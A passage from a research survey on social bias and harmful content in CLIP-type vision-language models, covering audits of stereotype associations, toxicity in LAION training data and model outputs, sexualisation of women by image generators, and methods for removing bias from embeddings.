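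Black and Latino faces rarely appeared in the top 100 for words about behaviour. Among political words, even the one closest to Black faces, "populist", had a C-ASC of −0.07, which means it fitted the other faces slightly better. Hamidieh and colleagues connect this pattern with dehumanisation, the denial of ordinary human qualities to a group. Another possible explanation is that this model, like the one Hausladen and colleagues tested, gives Black faces lower scores for any caption about a person. The So-B-IT scores can't distinguish between the two explanations because they don't subtract the score for a neutral caption.

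The MMBias tests compare two groups at a time. For a picture $x$, let $\phi(x)$ be its average similarity to the negative words minus its average similarity to the positive ones. The effect size for groups $X$ and $Y$ is

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}\phi(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}\phi(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{z\in X\cup Y}\,\phi(z)}$$

A positive value means that the first group lies closer to the negative words. In the smallest of OpenAI's transformer-based CLIP models, Muslims scored 1.72 compared with Christians, Jews 1.69 compared with Christians, and gay people 1.67 compared with heterosexual people. People with mental disabilities scored 1.48 compared with people without disabilities, and Arabs 1.28 compared with Americans. With groups of equal size, $d$ cannot exceed 2, and the highest scores are close to that limit, so there was little overlap between the two groups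 of pictures. These values are not comparable with a C-ASC of 1.05, which compares one group with six others on a single word.

Because CLIP has separate image and text encoders, Janghorbani and de Melo could also test each encoder alone. For Muslims compared with Buddhists, $d$ was 1.53 when both the groups and the attributes were pictures and 0.69 when both were text. The image encoder may therefore contribute more to this association, although the text test had only about 20 phrases per group. Two other models, ALBEF and ViLT, merge picture and text before scoring them and so give no separate vectors. Measured by differences in matching probability, these models also favoured Christians over Muslims and Jews, but showed much less bias by nationality.

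Hazirbas and colleagues tested for a cruder association, the labelling of people as animals. They used Casual Conversations, a collection of more than 70,000 videos of some 8,500 people who stated their own age and gender. The possible labels were the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, plus "people" and "face". The researchers counted 20 labels as harmful when applied to a person: 18 kinds of monkey and ape, "pig" and "cockroach". A prediction was harmful if at least three of the model's five top-ranked labels were in this group.

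On average, CLIP models made harmful predictions for 72.9% of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest. For BLIP-2, a later model with extra training in captioning, the rates were 44.5% and 6.7%. The ratios are about 3.4 and 6.6, which Hazirbas and colleagues round to "4-7x". The rates are high partly because the list has only two labels for people, so at least three of everyone's top five labels must be something else. The list is less likely to explain the gap between skin tones, because the models chose from the same labels for everyone. Unlucky frames don't explain all the harmful predictions either, since for 245 of 5,566 people, the same model made a harmful prediction in every one of their videos.

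The two models differed in which gender received more harmful predictions. A small CLIP model made harmful predictions for 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 made them for 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men. Size had no consistent effect on how often CLIP models made harmful predictions, but larger encoders were more confident in them. A product that shows only labels above a confidence cut-off could therefore show more harmful labels after an upgrade to a larger encoder, even if the model produced the same number of wrong labels.

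Covering part of the face with a mask, glasses or a beard lowered the rate of harmful predictions. Hazirbas and colleagues suggest that the models rely on features such as the mouth and nose. Glasses may also lower the rate because "sunglasses" is an ImageNet label and can push an animal label out of the top five predictions.

### What else differs between the pictures

Two groups of photographs may get different scores because the photographs differ in something other than group membership. Hausladen and colleagues tested this with their synthetic faces by changing one attribute at a time. Smiling changed CLIP's scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Replacing one synthetic person with another of the same race and gender had a larger effect than any of these. If one group smiles more in a photo collection, an auditor could mistake the effect of smiling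 for a stereotype about that group.

Controlling these attributes also revealed patterns that are hard to see in ordinary photographs. Competence scores were lowest for frowning Black women and highest for broadly smiling Black women. Black women's competence scores also fell most steeply with age. The age patterns were much less clear in FairFace and UTKFace, another collection of real portraits. Uncontrolled smiles and lighting may have obscured a real effect in those photographs, or the effect may depend on how the synthetic faces were made. The study tested only one version of CLIP, so other models may not show the same pattern.

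In everyday photographs, objects and backgrounds can also indicate a person's gender. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) studied four photograph collections that researchers use to measure gender bias. They trained simple classifiers to guess whether a photograph showed a man or a woman without seeing the person. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the picture were right 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the collection, and those given only the background were right 58% to 66% of the time. Lighting was of little use in three of the four collections.

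The team then altered the photographs and measured bias again. For each caption they took the 1,000 best matches from a set with equal numbers of men and women and computed

$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_{g}\,\log\frac{\text{share of }g\text{ in the top }k}{1/2}$$

This is the version of Max Skew that researchers use for ranked search results. It compares a group's share of the top $k$ with an equal share, whereas the version that Al Sahili and colleagues used for labels compares two groups' rates with each other. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the score by between 3% and 22%, depending on the model and the collection. Blurring the background slightly changed it by up to 43%, and blurring it strongly by up to 51%. Changes in lighting mostly moved it by less than 3%, which suggests that the score isn't sensitive to every edit. The edits also changed how the models ranked by bias. For the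 caption "a photo of an unkind person", a SigLIP model's top ten results before and after a slight blur shared only one picture.

Hirota and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that such tests reflect the models' responses to surroundings more than gender bias itself. Pictures with black rectangles or blurred rooms are unusual, and a change in the score doesn't show which of the two measurements was more accurate. People who search for "a photo of a doctor" also get photographs with their backgrounds, so they see any excess of men in the results, whatever caused it. The cause does matter for the remedy, because if CLIP ranks the men higher for standing in offices, removing information about gender from its vectors may leave much of the excess in place.

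They propose publishing a sensitivity figure next to every bias score. They would trust a model with a bias of 0.05 that shifts by 10% under such edits more than one with a bias of 0.03 that shifts by 50%. They also suggest multiplying the bias by $1+\alpha\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the average shift and $\alpha$ is a weight the auditor chooses. This combined score ranks the two models as they do only if $\alpha$ is above 2, so publishing bias and sensitivity separately is safer.

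In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) found a related problem using unedited pictures. They sorted one of the same photo collections into groups by content, such as sport, music and people walking, and measured bias in 29 CLIP-type models within each group. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. The ranking of the models clearly resembled the overall ranking only on watermarked photographs, where the correlation was 0.59 for gender and 0.56 for skin tone. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because a group could have as few as 100 pictures. Even so, the results give developers a reason to test a model on the kind of pictures their product will handle.

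### Whose stereotypes?

Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their word list leans towards Western concerns. It includes "republican", "redneck" and "anti-american" but no words about caste, for example. FairFace's seven categories have similar gaps. "Black" covers people from Nigeria, Brazil and the United States, who face different stereotypes, and a gender label of man or woman leaves out everyone else. The Chicago Face Database and the word ratings behind several tests come largely from North America. A low score on these tests is therefore weak evidence about a product for users in India or Indonesia.

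A single group can also get opposite results depending on how the test represents it. In the 131-model audit by Ghate and colleagues, older people had more pleasant associations than younger people in tests that used pictures, but less pleasant ones in tests that used names and words. On average, the models also placed the faces of African Americans slightly closer to pleasant words than those of European Americans. In the retrieval study by Ghate and colleagues, which used different faces and three models, Black women and Black men had the most negative associations of six groups. That study combined tests with faces and tests with written group names, which may explain part of the conflict. Neither result justifies saying that CLIP in general favors or disfavors a group.

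### Newer encoders

The audits from 2021 to 2024 are now mostly of historical interest. So-B-IT, MMBias, and the studies by Hausladen, Hazirbas and their colleagues tested OpenAI's original CLIP models, early OpenCLIP models and a few other models from 2021 to 2023.

The 131-model audit also includes models trained on DataComp, MetaCLIP, DFN and WebLI, which are larger or more carefully filtered collections of image-text pairs. In 79% of 3,406 results, the association matched the direction that psychologists have documented in people. The choice of training collection had a significant effect, but model size, architecture and the number of training pairs did not. On average, effect sizes were 0.61 higher in models trained on DFN than in models trained on CC12M. The difference from CC12M was 0.39 for WebLI and 0.35 for OpenAI's own data. DFN's makers used a neural network to select the training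 pairs, while CC12M's makers replaced personal names with the word "person".

Ghate and colleagues take this as evidence that filtering for better performance makes social bias worse. They may well be right, but their estimate mixes social bias with harmless knowledge. Eight of the 26 tests measure whether a model associates pleasantness more with flowers than with insects, or more with musical instruments than with weapons. Models that perform better on standard tasks also scored higher on these eight tests, so part of DFN's 0.61 may reflect these harmless associations rather than social bias. For race and age, the link between performance and bias was mostly not significant.

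Hirota and colleagues also tested SigLIP and CoCa, a model that combines contrastive training with captioning. Blacking out objects affected SigLIP less than it affected the CLIP models, but blurring the background affected both about equally. SigLIP 2, the starting point for the encoder in Qwen3-VL, came out just after the 131-model audit. The results for older encoders don't show how it would score.

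### Does the bias reach later tasks?

Ghate and colleagues' retrieval study tested whether audits of encoders predict the behavior of products that use the vectors without further training. In one experiment they took 1,000 portraits of each group, many of them blends of two faces. They measured whether each portrait lay closer to 25 very positive or 25 very negative words, then retrieved the 500 best-matching words from a list of about 20,000 and averaged their pleasantness. The words retrieved for portraits with more negative associations were more negative. Across 114 such analyses with CLIP and BLIP-2, the average rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 means that both measures rank the portraits identically.

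Some of this agreement comes from how the measures are calculated, since both use the same cosine similarities and overlapping word lists. Ghate and colleagues note that the correlations still varied by group. In one experiment with BLIP-2, they ranged from 0.51 for Asian men to 0.86 for White women, which a purely mechanical link would not produce. The larger CLIP model often had higher correlations than the smaller one, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The encoder's associations are therefore a good guide to the results of a search engine that ranks pictures directly by CLIP's scores.

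The link between bias in an encoder and bias in a model's output is much weaker when the encoder is part of a model that generates text. Ramos and colleagues chose ten CLIP-type models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each one to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained only the small network between the two. They then compared the encoders' bias with bias in the finished models' captions and answers to questions about pictures. None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large 6% of the time.

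Ramos and colleagues' explanation is that training makes the encoders' outputs more alike, because it adapts them all to the same fixed language model. The average similarity between the ten models' vector spaces rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 after it (1 means identical). If the spaces become nearly the same, little distinguishes a less biased encoder from the others.

This doesn't show that an encoder's stereotypes disappear. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to count as significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. All ten encoders may also share an association and pass it on equally, in which case no correlation would appear. The tests of the finished models measured accuracy for different groups and links between gender or skin tone and the words in captions and answers, but they didn't check whether a model would call a man in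 a portrait a terrorist.

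## Measuring harmful content in training data and in model behaviour

Researchers count hateful, sexual or violent material in the training data, and then in the text and images a model retrieves or generates. These counts show how much of this material the model learned from and how readily it produces more, which comparisons between groups don't show. Nobody can check millions of captions and images by hand, so researchers use other software to classify most of them, and its errors affect the counts.

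### Two audits of LAION

OpenAI did not publish the data behind CLIP, so auditors examined LAION-400M, an open collection meant as a substitute. Its makers took pictures and their alt text (descriptions for people who can't see the pictures) from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2021. They discarded every pair with a CLIP cosine similarity below 0.3, which left about 414 million pairs. That filter only checks whether a caption matches its picture, so an insulting caption passes if CLIP scores it as a good match.

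In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) searched LAION-400M for everyday words such as "big", "Nigerian" and "aunty". The searches returned pornographic pictures, and some results showed sexual violence. LAION's makers had estimated that less than 1% of the collection was NSFW. Both findings can be right, because the search page ranked pictures by their CLIP similarity to the query, and 1% of the collection would be about four million pictures, more than enough to fill the first page of results.

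The team also counted captions directly, without the search engine. Of the 37,769 captions that contained "Latina", 28% had at least one of seven words such as "porn" and "hot" in the caption or the web address, as did 34% of the 34,516 that contained "Desi", a word for South Asians. The true shares are probably lower, since "hot" has innocent uses and a plain text search may find it inside "photo". LAION's own NSFW flag, which CLIP derived from the picture, marked only 9% of the "Latina" pairs that matched the word list as NSFW and 38% as unlikely to be. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the flag is unreliable, though some of the disagreement must come from their crude word list.

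Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, an English collection of about two billion pairs. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second. An open-source language tool, pysentimiento, gave each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions that score above a threshold $t$:

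$$\text{HCR}(t)=100\times\frac{\text{number of captions with a score above }t}{\text{number of captions}}$$

With a threshold of 0.5 on any of the three scores, the rate of flagged captions was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en, a rise of about 15%. The audit reports a more cautious rise of nearly 12%, which compares the top of the first estimate's confidence interval (0.304%) with the bottom of the second's (0.341%). The larger collection has fewer than 50 additional flagged captions per 100,000, but the total number of flagged captions rose from about 1.2 million to about 8 million.

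The comparison doesn't establish that size was the cause. LAION's makers also lowered the similarity cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28, and Birhane and colleagues suspect that the larger dataset drew on lower-quality parts of the web. The language tool's scores are also debatable in places. It gave a hate score of 0.902 to a partisan headline claiming that government spending would go to illegal immigrants, and readers would disagree about whether that headline is hateful or merely political.

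LAION-2B-en includes an NSFW score for each picture, and its makers recommend removing pictures that score 0.5 or more. Among those pictures, 6.25% had a caption that was probably hateful, compared with 0.24% among the rest. But the filter flags so few pictures, under 2% by these figures, that roughly 70% of the hateful captions would remain. An audit also found captions about sexual violence against women attached to inoffensive photographs, and a classifier that processes only the picture cannot detect such captions.

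They recommend filtering images and text together and publishing the raw scores instead of a yes-or-no flag. A developer whose model illustrates children's stories could then set a stricter limit than one whose model produces stock photographs.

### Stereotypes in ordinary captions

A caption can contribute to a stereotype without containing an offensive word. Hamidieh and colleagues searched LAION-400M for captions that named an occupation and contained at least one gendered pronoun. The pronouns were female in 69.0% of cases for "nurse" (18,742 captions) and male in 74.2% of cases for "CEO" (11,939 captions). They were 72.1% female for "maid" and 67.4% male for "farmer". For "assistant", they were 56.4% male, contrary to the usual stereotype.

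No NSFW filter would or should flag the caption "she works as a nurse". The stereotype comes from the proportions of pronouns across thousands of such captions, which training turns into distances between vectors. Pronoun counts measure the stereotype only roughly, because a pronoun may refer to the nurse's patient, and because women do make up most of the nursing workforce, so part of the imbalance is accurate. Also, the OpenCLIP model that the team examined most closely was trained on LAION-2B, not on the smaller collection in which they counted pronouns.

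### Removing duplicates and rewriting captions

Developers can unintentionally change these proportions when they delete the many near-identical pictures in web collections to save training time. SemDeDup, one method for doing this, turns each picture into a CLIP vector, sorts the vectors into clusters and keeps one picture from each set of near-duplicates. Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, used SemDeDup to halve LAION-400M, then trained one CLIP model on the full collection and another on the remaining half.

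On ImageNet, the right label was among the model's top five guesses 89.9% of the time with the full data and 89.7% with half. The team also ran 240 searches of FairFace portraits for people with good or bad traits, such as "smart". A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the changes in average Max Skew, in the version for ranked results. It rose from 0.123 to 0.153 for gender, but fell from 0.432 to 0.401 for race and from 0.241 to 0.224 for age.

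FairDeDup, the team's alternative, changes which picture is kept from each set of near-duplicates. The developer lists the groups that matter, in this case 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. The program then keeps the picture most similar to the group least represented so far in the set's cluster. It handles clusters separately so that extra pictures of female nurses can't make up for missing pictures of female doctors.

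With this method, gender skew was 0.125, almost the same as with the full data. Race skew fell to 0.372, but age skew rose to 0.296. The program uses CLIP to recognise the groups, so CLIP's errors affect the selection. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Another option is to keep the pictures and replace the text. *From Pixels to Prose* (Singla, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision to describe the 16.4 million web pictures in the PixelProse collection. At a cut-off of 0.2, a text classifier called Detoxify flagged 0.75% of the original captions (about 123,000) and 0.13% of the new ones (about 21,000), even though the new captions are five times as long. These percentages aren't comparable with the Hate Content Rate, which uses a different tool and a higher cut-off.

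Rewriting captions does not change the images, so a collection still needs a separate check for harmful ones. PixelProse drew its images from sources that had already been filtered for NSFW content. Singla and colleagues also compared images from one source with a database of known child abuse material. This check had become pressing after LAION withdrew its largest collection because it contained such material. They removed 92 matches, which they think were probably false alarms.

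The new captions contained more phone numbers and e-mail addresses than the old ones because Gemini copied text from the pictures, so the team had to add a step to remove personal details. A low toxicity score doesn't rule out stereotypes. If Gemini tended to call women in scrubs nurses and men in scrubs doctors, those captions would still get low toxicity scores.

### Testing searches, captions and drawings

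To test a search model, researchers mix safe and unsafe pictures, run harmless queries and count the unsafe pictures near the top of the results. For $Q$ queries and the first $k$ results of each, the unsafe share is

$$U@k=\frac{\text{number of unsafe pictures among the first }k\text{ results of all queries}}{Qk}$$

This number depends on the share of unsafe pictures in the collection. A random ranking scores 50% if half of the pictures are unsafe and 1% if 1% are. A result therefore needs to be compared with chance or with another model, such as one trained on DataComp, whose source pool went through an NSFW filter.

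Models that generate text or images can give different outputs for the same input, so researchers run them several times on each input. They report either the share of all outputs that a classifier flags or the share of inputs that lead to at least one flagged output. The second figure grows with the number of runs. If each caption has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the probability that at least one of ten captions is flagged is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

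Much of this measurement relies on three classifiers: NudeNet, Q16 and Perspective API. NudeNet locates exposed body parts in a picture, so it doesn't detect violence. Q16 covers a wider range of disturbing pictures. It compares a picture's CLIP vector with vectors learned from photographs that people rated for their moral content, so it may share blind spots with the CLIP-based models it helps to test. Perspective API, a Google service, scores how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. It receives only the text, so it can miss a caption that is harmful only because of its picture, such as "an ape in a suit" used as a racist insult under a picture of a man.

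### ToViLaG: harmful captions and harmful pictures

In *ToViLaG*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2023) tested both captioning models and image generators. For the captioning test they collected 21,559 pornographic, violent or bloody pictures. Each model wrote ten captions per picture, and Perspective API scored them.

| Captioning model | Pictures with at least one toxic caption |
|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 0.7% |
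| VinVL | 2.1% |
| OFA | 3.4% |
| GIT | 11.6% |
| GRIT | 12.8% |
| LLaVA | 29.3% |
| BLIP | 32.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 40.4% |

The three models with the lowest rates were trained on small, clean datasets, and the others on larger, noisier web data. Wang and colleagues think this may explain the gap, but the models also differ in design and size. A more basic problem is that the test uses explicit pictures and counts "naked" as a toxic word, so a model can fail by describing a nude accurately. A model that never learned words for nudity would pass. A blind user who wants to know what a picture shows might prefer the model that describes the nudity.

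In the image-generation test, six models each generated ten images for each of 21,805 toxic captions. The team then checked the images with three classifiers it had trained to recognise pornography, violence and blood. Stable Diffusion generated at least one unsafe image for 23% of the captions, and CogView2 for 8%.

The team also built 902 prompts with no toxic wording, using software that replaced words until Stable Diffusion was likely to draw something unsafe. Stable Diffusion failed on all 902, as expected, because the software chose words to make it fail. The results for generators not used in the search are better evidence. CogView2 failed on 45% of the prompts and CLIP-GEN on 7%.

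A generator that draws violence on request differs from one that adds it unasked. To measure this, the team proposed a score called WInToRe, which compares inputs with outputs at a series of thresholds $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_M$:

$$W=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\text{share of inputs above }\tau_m-\text{share of outputs above }\tau_m\right]$$

If the thresholds are numerous and evenly spaced between 0 and 1, $W$ is the average toxicity of the inputs minus the average toxicity of the outputs. Higher values are better. Stable Diffusion scored −0.19 on the harmless-looking prompts, meaning its pictures were more toxic than the prompts. On the toxic captions, all six generators scored between 0.79 and 0.81, so the measure barely separated them. It also subtracts a picture classifier's score from a text classifier's score, which assumes that a score of 0.5 means the same amount of harm on both.

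The team also tested the effect of training data directly by training several models further on 100,000 image-text pairs, 1% to 10% of which were toxic. The models generally became more toxic as that share rose. Pairs in which both the image and the caption were toxic increased toxicity more than pairs in which only one was, probably because they link toxic images and text more explicitly. When 5% of the pairs had both a toxic image and a toxic caption, Stable Diffusion's WInToRe score fell from 0.801 to 0.779.

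The team then tried to reduce toxicity in three captioning models. They inserted a small trainable layer after the image encoder and left the captioning model's own weights unchanged. A separate classifier predicts from the layer's output $z$ whether the training pair was toxic. Training adjusts the layer to lower

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(y_i\mid z_i)+\beta\,D(z,a)$$

Here $q(y_i\mid z_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to the target caption, $a$ is the toxicity label, and $D$ estimates how strongly $z$ and $a$ depend on each other. The first term preserves the caption, and the second, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.01, removes information about toxicity. The training set had 5,000 harmless and 5,000 toxic pairs.

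Captions from the large version of BLIP were scored with ROUGE, which measures how many words a caption shares with a reference caption, and CLIPScore, which measures how well the caption matches the picture according to CLIP.

| Version | Pictures with at least one toxic caption | ROUGE | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.6% | 42.0 | 28.2 |
| With a list of blocked words | 26.7% | 41.9 | 28.0 |
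| With the trained layer | 5.2% | 25.4 | 17.5 |

Blocking words kept the quality but left most of the toxicity, whereas the trained layer removed most of the toxicity and greatly reduced quality. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in quality to measures that count words shared with the reference, since a caption without its offensive words no longer matches it. This can't explain the fall in CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the picture instead of counting shared words.

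Two people compared 50 captions from each version and found no difference in quality. They rated the new caption less toxic in all 50 cases, but the original model had written a toxic caption for only about a third of the pictures, so the 50 may not have been typical. GIT showed a similar trade-off to BLIP. GRIT's captions improved, apparently because the weaker model benefited from extra training, but its toxicity fell only from 12.8% to 9.4%.

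### Detectors that flag women more often

*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three NSFW image classifiers on paintings and other artworks. Two of them wrongly flagged works showing women significantly more often than works showing men. False alarms were most common for art from before the twentieth century.

*Large image datasets* (2020) ran an open-source detector on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Categories dominated by young women scored highest, with two-piece swimwear averaging 0.859 out of 1. Some of that score reflected a real problem, because the category included voyeuristic photographs taken on beaches, but the score can't distinguish those from ordinary holiday pictures.

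Unequal false alarms can make a fair generator look unfair. Suppose 1% of a generator's pictures are unsafe for both sexes, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 2% of the safe pictures of men and 6% of the safe pictures of women. It will report about 3% for men and 7% for women. If people check a sample for each group, researchers can correct the figure. Let $r$ be the reported rate, $s$ the share of unsafe pictures that the detector catches and $f$ the share of safe pictures that it flags. The true rate is then

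$$\pi=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

For the women in this example, that gives (0.0694 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06), or 1%. Using the same detector to filter training data would do further damage, because it would delete ordinary pictures of women at three times the rate of ordinary pictures of men.

### Sexualised pictures of women

Much of the evidence that generators sexualise women comes from the kind of detector used on ImageNet. Wolfe and colleagues also used one, but the gap they found between generated pictures of girls and boys is probably too wide for false positives alone to explain. People who labelled some of the pictures by hand confirmed the detector's results.

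The study tested CLIP without a detector. One test used a narrow sample of ten white women, photographed showing different emotions, once in a black shirt and once in a bra. In seven of nine models, captions that mentioned anger matched the pictures with the shirt significantly better, and in five models the same was true of sadness. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the score suggested that CLIP relied less on the women's faces when they were partly clothed. The sexual association with professional women varied by field. It was significant in seven of the nine models for doctors but in only three for scientists.

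Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, extended the detector test to other nationalities. They had Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw 50 pictures for each prompt of the form "a front-facing photo of a woman from Peru". The detector's average scores for its category of sexually suggestive pictures included these:

| Woman from | Average score |
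|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 |
| Colombia | 0.73 |
| Peru | 0.63 |
| Mexico | 0.62 |
| India | 0.39 |
| USA | 0.32 |
| Egypt | 0.28 |
| UK | 0.16 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 |
| Japan | 0.13 |

The average for prompts about men was 0.04. The generator's safety filter replaced 17 of the 150 pictures for Venezuela, Colombia and Peru with black squares. Without the filter, the scores for South American women would have been even higher.

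The title's claim about women of color is broader than these results support. Women from Ethiopia and Japan scored slightly lower than women from the UK, and women from Egypt scored lower than women from the USA. The results mainly show a strong pattern for Latin America. The exact values also call for caution because Colombia's average scores for "suggestive" and "neutral" add up to 1.24, although the detector's probabilities for all five categories should add up to 1.

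In response to doubts about the detector, Ghosh and Caliskan note that it had earlier missed pictures that people considered sexual, so it probably understates the problem. The detector may still not err equally for women of every nationality, but they also looked through the pictures themselves. The pictures of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American women emphasised their bodies. The training data is a likely cause. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites a count by Bloomberg News in which 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms.

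*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings instead of a detector. Sixty women and non-binary people in the UK rated 1,200 pictures on a scale from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work), with three ratings per picture. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from F-Lite, whose developers say they trained it only on safe-for-work images. Of the ratings, 22% were 4 or higher, and the two generators did not differ significantly. The labels on F-Lite's training images may have missed some not-safe-for-work material. Measuring how much the filtering helped would also require a version of F-Lite trained on unfiltered images.

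In this study, pictures from neutral prompts about women were rated significantly less sexualised than pictures from flattering prompts about men. Unflattering descriptions of women raised the ratings again. Some of the difference from Ghosh and Caliskan's results may be due to the prompts. This study's prompts asked for full-length photographs and often described parts of the body, whereas Ghosh and Caliskan's asked for front-facing photographs and named only a nationality and a gender.

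## Removing stereotype associations from embedding models

Training a new CLIP on better data costs too much for most developers, so researchers usually keep the trained model and correct the vectors it produces. Some methods change the text vectors, some the image vectors and some both. They also differ in whether they need labelled photographs, further training or access to the model's weights.

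Nearly all methods for removing stereotype associations from embedding models aim to treat groups defined by gender, race or age equally. The usual test is the ranked version of Max Skew, computed for the 1,000 FairFace portraits that best match captions such as "a photo of a smart person". For two genders, a Max Skew of 0.34 means that about 70% of the results show one gender, and 0.10 means about 55%.

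### Projecting out a direction

The simplest approach finds the direction in CLIP's space that stands for gender and removes it from the text vectors. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, do this with words alone. The developer writes captions that name only the attribute, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and makes their vectors the columns of a matrix $A$. The projection matrix is then

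$$P_0=I-A(A^TA)^{-1}A^T$$

Multiplying a text vector by $P_0$ removes the part that some combination of the columns could reproduce and keeps the rest.

In a two-dimensional example, the horizontal axis stands for gender, with men on the positive side, and the vertical axis stands for everything else that makes a picture look like a doctor. The caption "a photo of a doctor" is (0.28, 0.96), a photograph of a male doctor is (0.6, 0.8) and one of a female doctor is (−0.6, 0.8). The man's photograph scores 0.936 and the woman's scores 0.600. If $A$ has the single column (1, 0), the projection turns the caption into (0, 0.96), or (0, 1) after rescaling to length 1. Both photographs then score 0.8.

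Real prompts give a less clean direction. Suppose the column is (0.8, 0.6) because "a photo of a male" also lies close to pictures of men at work. After projection and rescaling, the caption becomes (−0.6, 0.8). The man then scores 0.28 and the woman scores 1, so the correction has reversed the gap and more than doubled it.

Adding a second prompt causes another problem. If "a photo of a female" is (−0.8, 0.6), the two columns span the whole plane, and the projection removes the caption completely. CLIP's space has hundreds of dimensions, so much more of the caption survives there, but the projection still deletes whatever the two prompts have in common. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* and use the difference between the prompts instead. In the two-dimensional example, the difference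 is (1.6, 0), which lies exactly along the gender axis.

Chuang and colleagues deal with imprecise directions by calibrating the matrix. They collect a set $S$ of caption pairs that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". They then look for a matrix $P$ that stays close to $P_0$ but brings the two vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ of each pair together:

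$$\min_P\ \lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert Pz_i-Pz_j\rVert^2$$

The solution needs no training, only one matrix inversion. Write $d=z_i-z_j$ for the difference between the two captions of a pair, and let $D$ be the average of $dd^T$ over all pairs. Then

$$P^*=P_0\,(I+\lambda D)^{-1}$$

The inverse shrinks a vector along the directions in which the captions in each pair differ. Suppose there is one pair, with embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), whose difference is (1.2, 0). At $\lambda=1000$, the value that Chuang and colleagues chose for search and classification, the inverse divides the horizontal coordinate by 1,441 and leaves the vertical coordinate unchanged, so the two embeddings nearly coincide. At $\lambda=1$, it would divide the horizontal coordinate by only 2.44.

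This method, usually called Bias Prompts, needs no images, group labels or model weights, and it leaves the image vectors unchanged. The original paper's tests used ten trait words such as "smart" and "evil". On a small CLIP model, gender skew fell from 0.206 to 0.102, race skew from 0.743 to 0.638 and age skew from 0.797 to 0.641. On a larger CLIP model, race skew fell more, from 0.768 to 0.461, but gender skew barely changed (0.206 to 0.200).

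Calibration made a clear difference in a test on birds, where the background can mislead the model about whether a bird lives on water or land. For the worst combination of bird and background, accuracy was 39.6% without any correction, 48.1% with the projection alone and 74.0% with calibration.

An older method, CLIP-clip, deletes the entries of each vector that carry the most information about gender. Its weakness is that a direction in the embedding space usually runs across many entries. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that bias is spread over a few linear subspaces, not confined to a few entries. They remove the whole subspace from which a linear classifier can recover an attribute such as gender, then add back a neutral average to preserve meaning. They report an average improvement of 18.5% across four fairness measures.

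### Learned corrections

A developer who has labelled photographs can use them to train a correction. In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) trained two tokens that go in front of every text query, without changing any of CLIP's weights.

The two tokens are trained against a small classifier called an adversary. CLIP scores each FairFace portrait against ten captions with the words "good", "evil", "smart", "dumb", "attractive", "unattractive", "lawful", "criminal", "friendly" and "unfriendly". The adversary learns to predict the person's gender from these ten scores alone, while training adjusts the tokens to make its predictions worse. If the adversary can do no better than chance, the scores no longer reveal gender.

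Training the tokens against the adversary can also reduce skew by making the scores meaningless. With the adversary alone, gender skew fell from 0.233 to 0.073, but the share of standard photo searches with the right picture in the first five results also fell, from 85.9% to 64.2%. Berg and colleagues therefore added CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss on captioned photographs. Skew then fell less, to 0.113, while search accuracy rose to 88.5%. The improvement over the original 85.9% probably comes from the extra training on captions, since the contrastive loss without the adversary gave 90.6%.

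They measured skew on the ten training words and 23 others, such as "lazy", "violent" and "honest". Although the adversary learned only gender, race skew also fell by about 40%. But the result depended on the training portraits. Tokens trained on FairFace reduced gender skew on UTKFace by 37%, while tokens trained on the smaller UTKFace reduced it on FairFace by only 8%.

Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, corrected the image vectors instead. They first trained a classifier to recognise race, gender and age from CLIP's vectors for 86,700 labelled FairFace portraits. They then froze it and trained a single linear layer $R$ that adds a correction to each image vector $v$, giving $v'=v+R(v)$. Training lowers

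$$w_1\lVert v-v'\rVert+w_2\sum_a m_a-\sum_a c_a H_a$$

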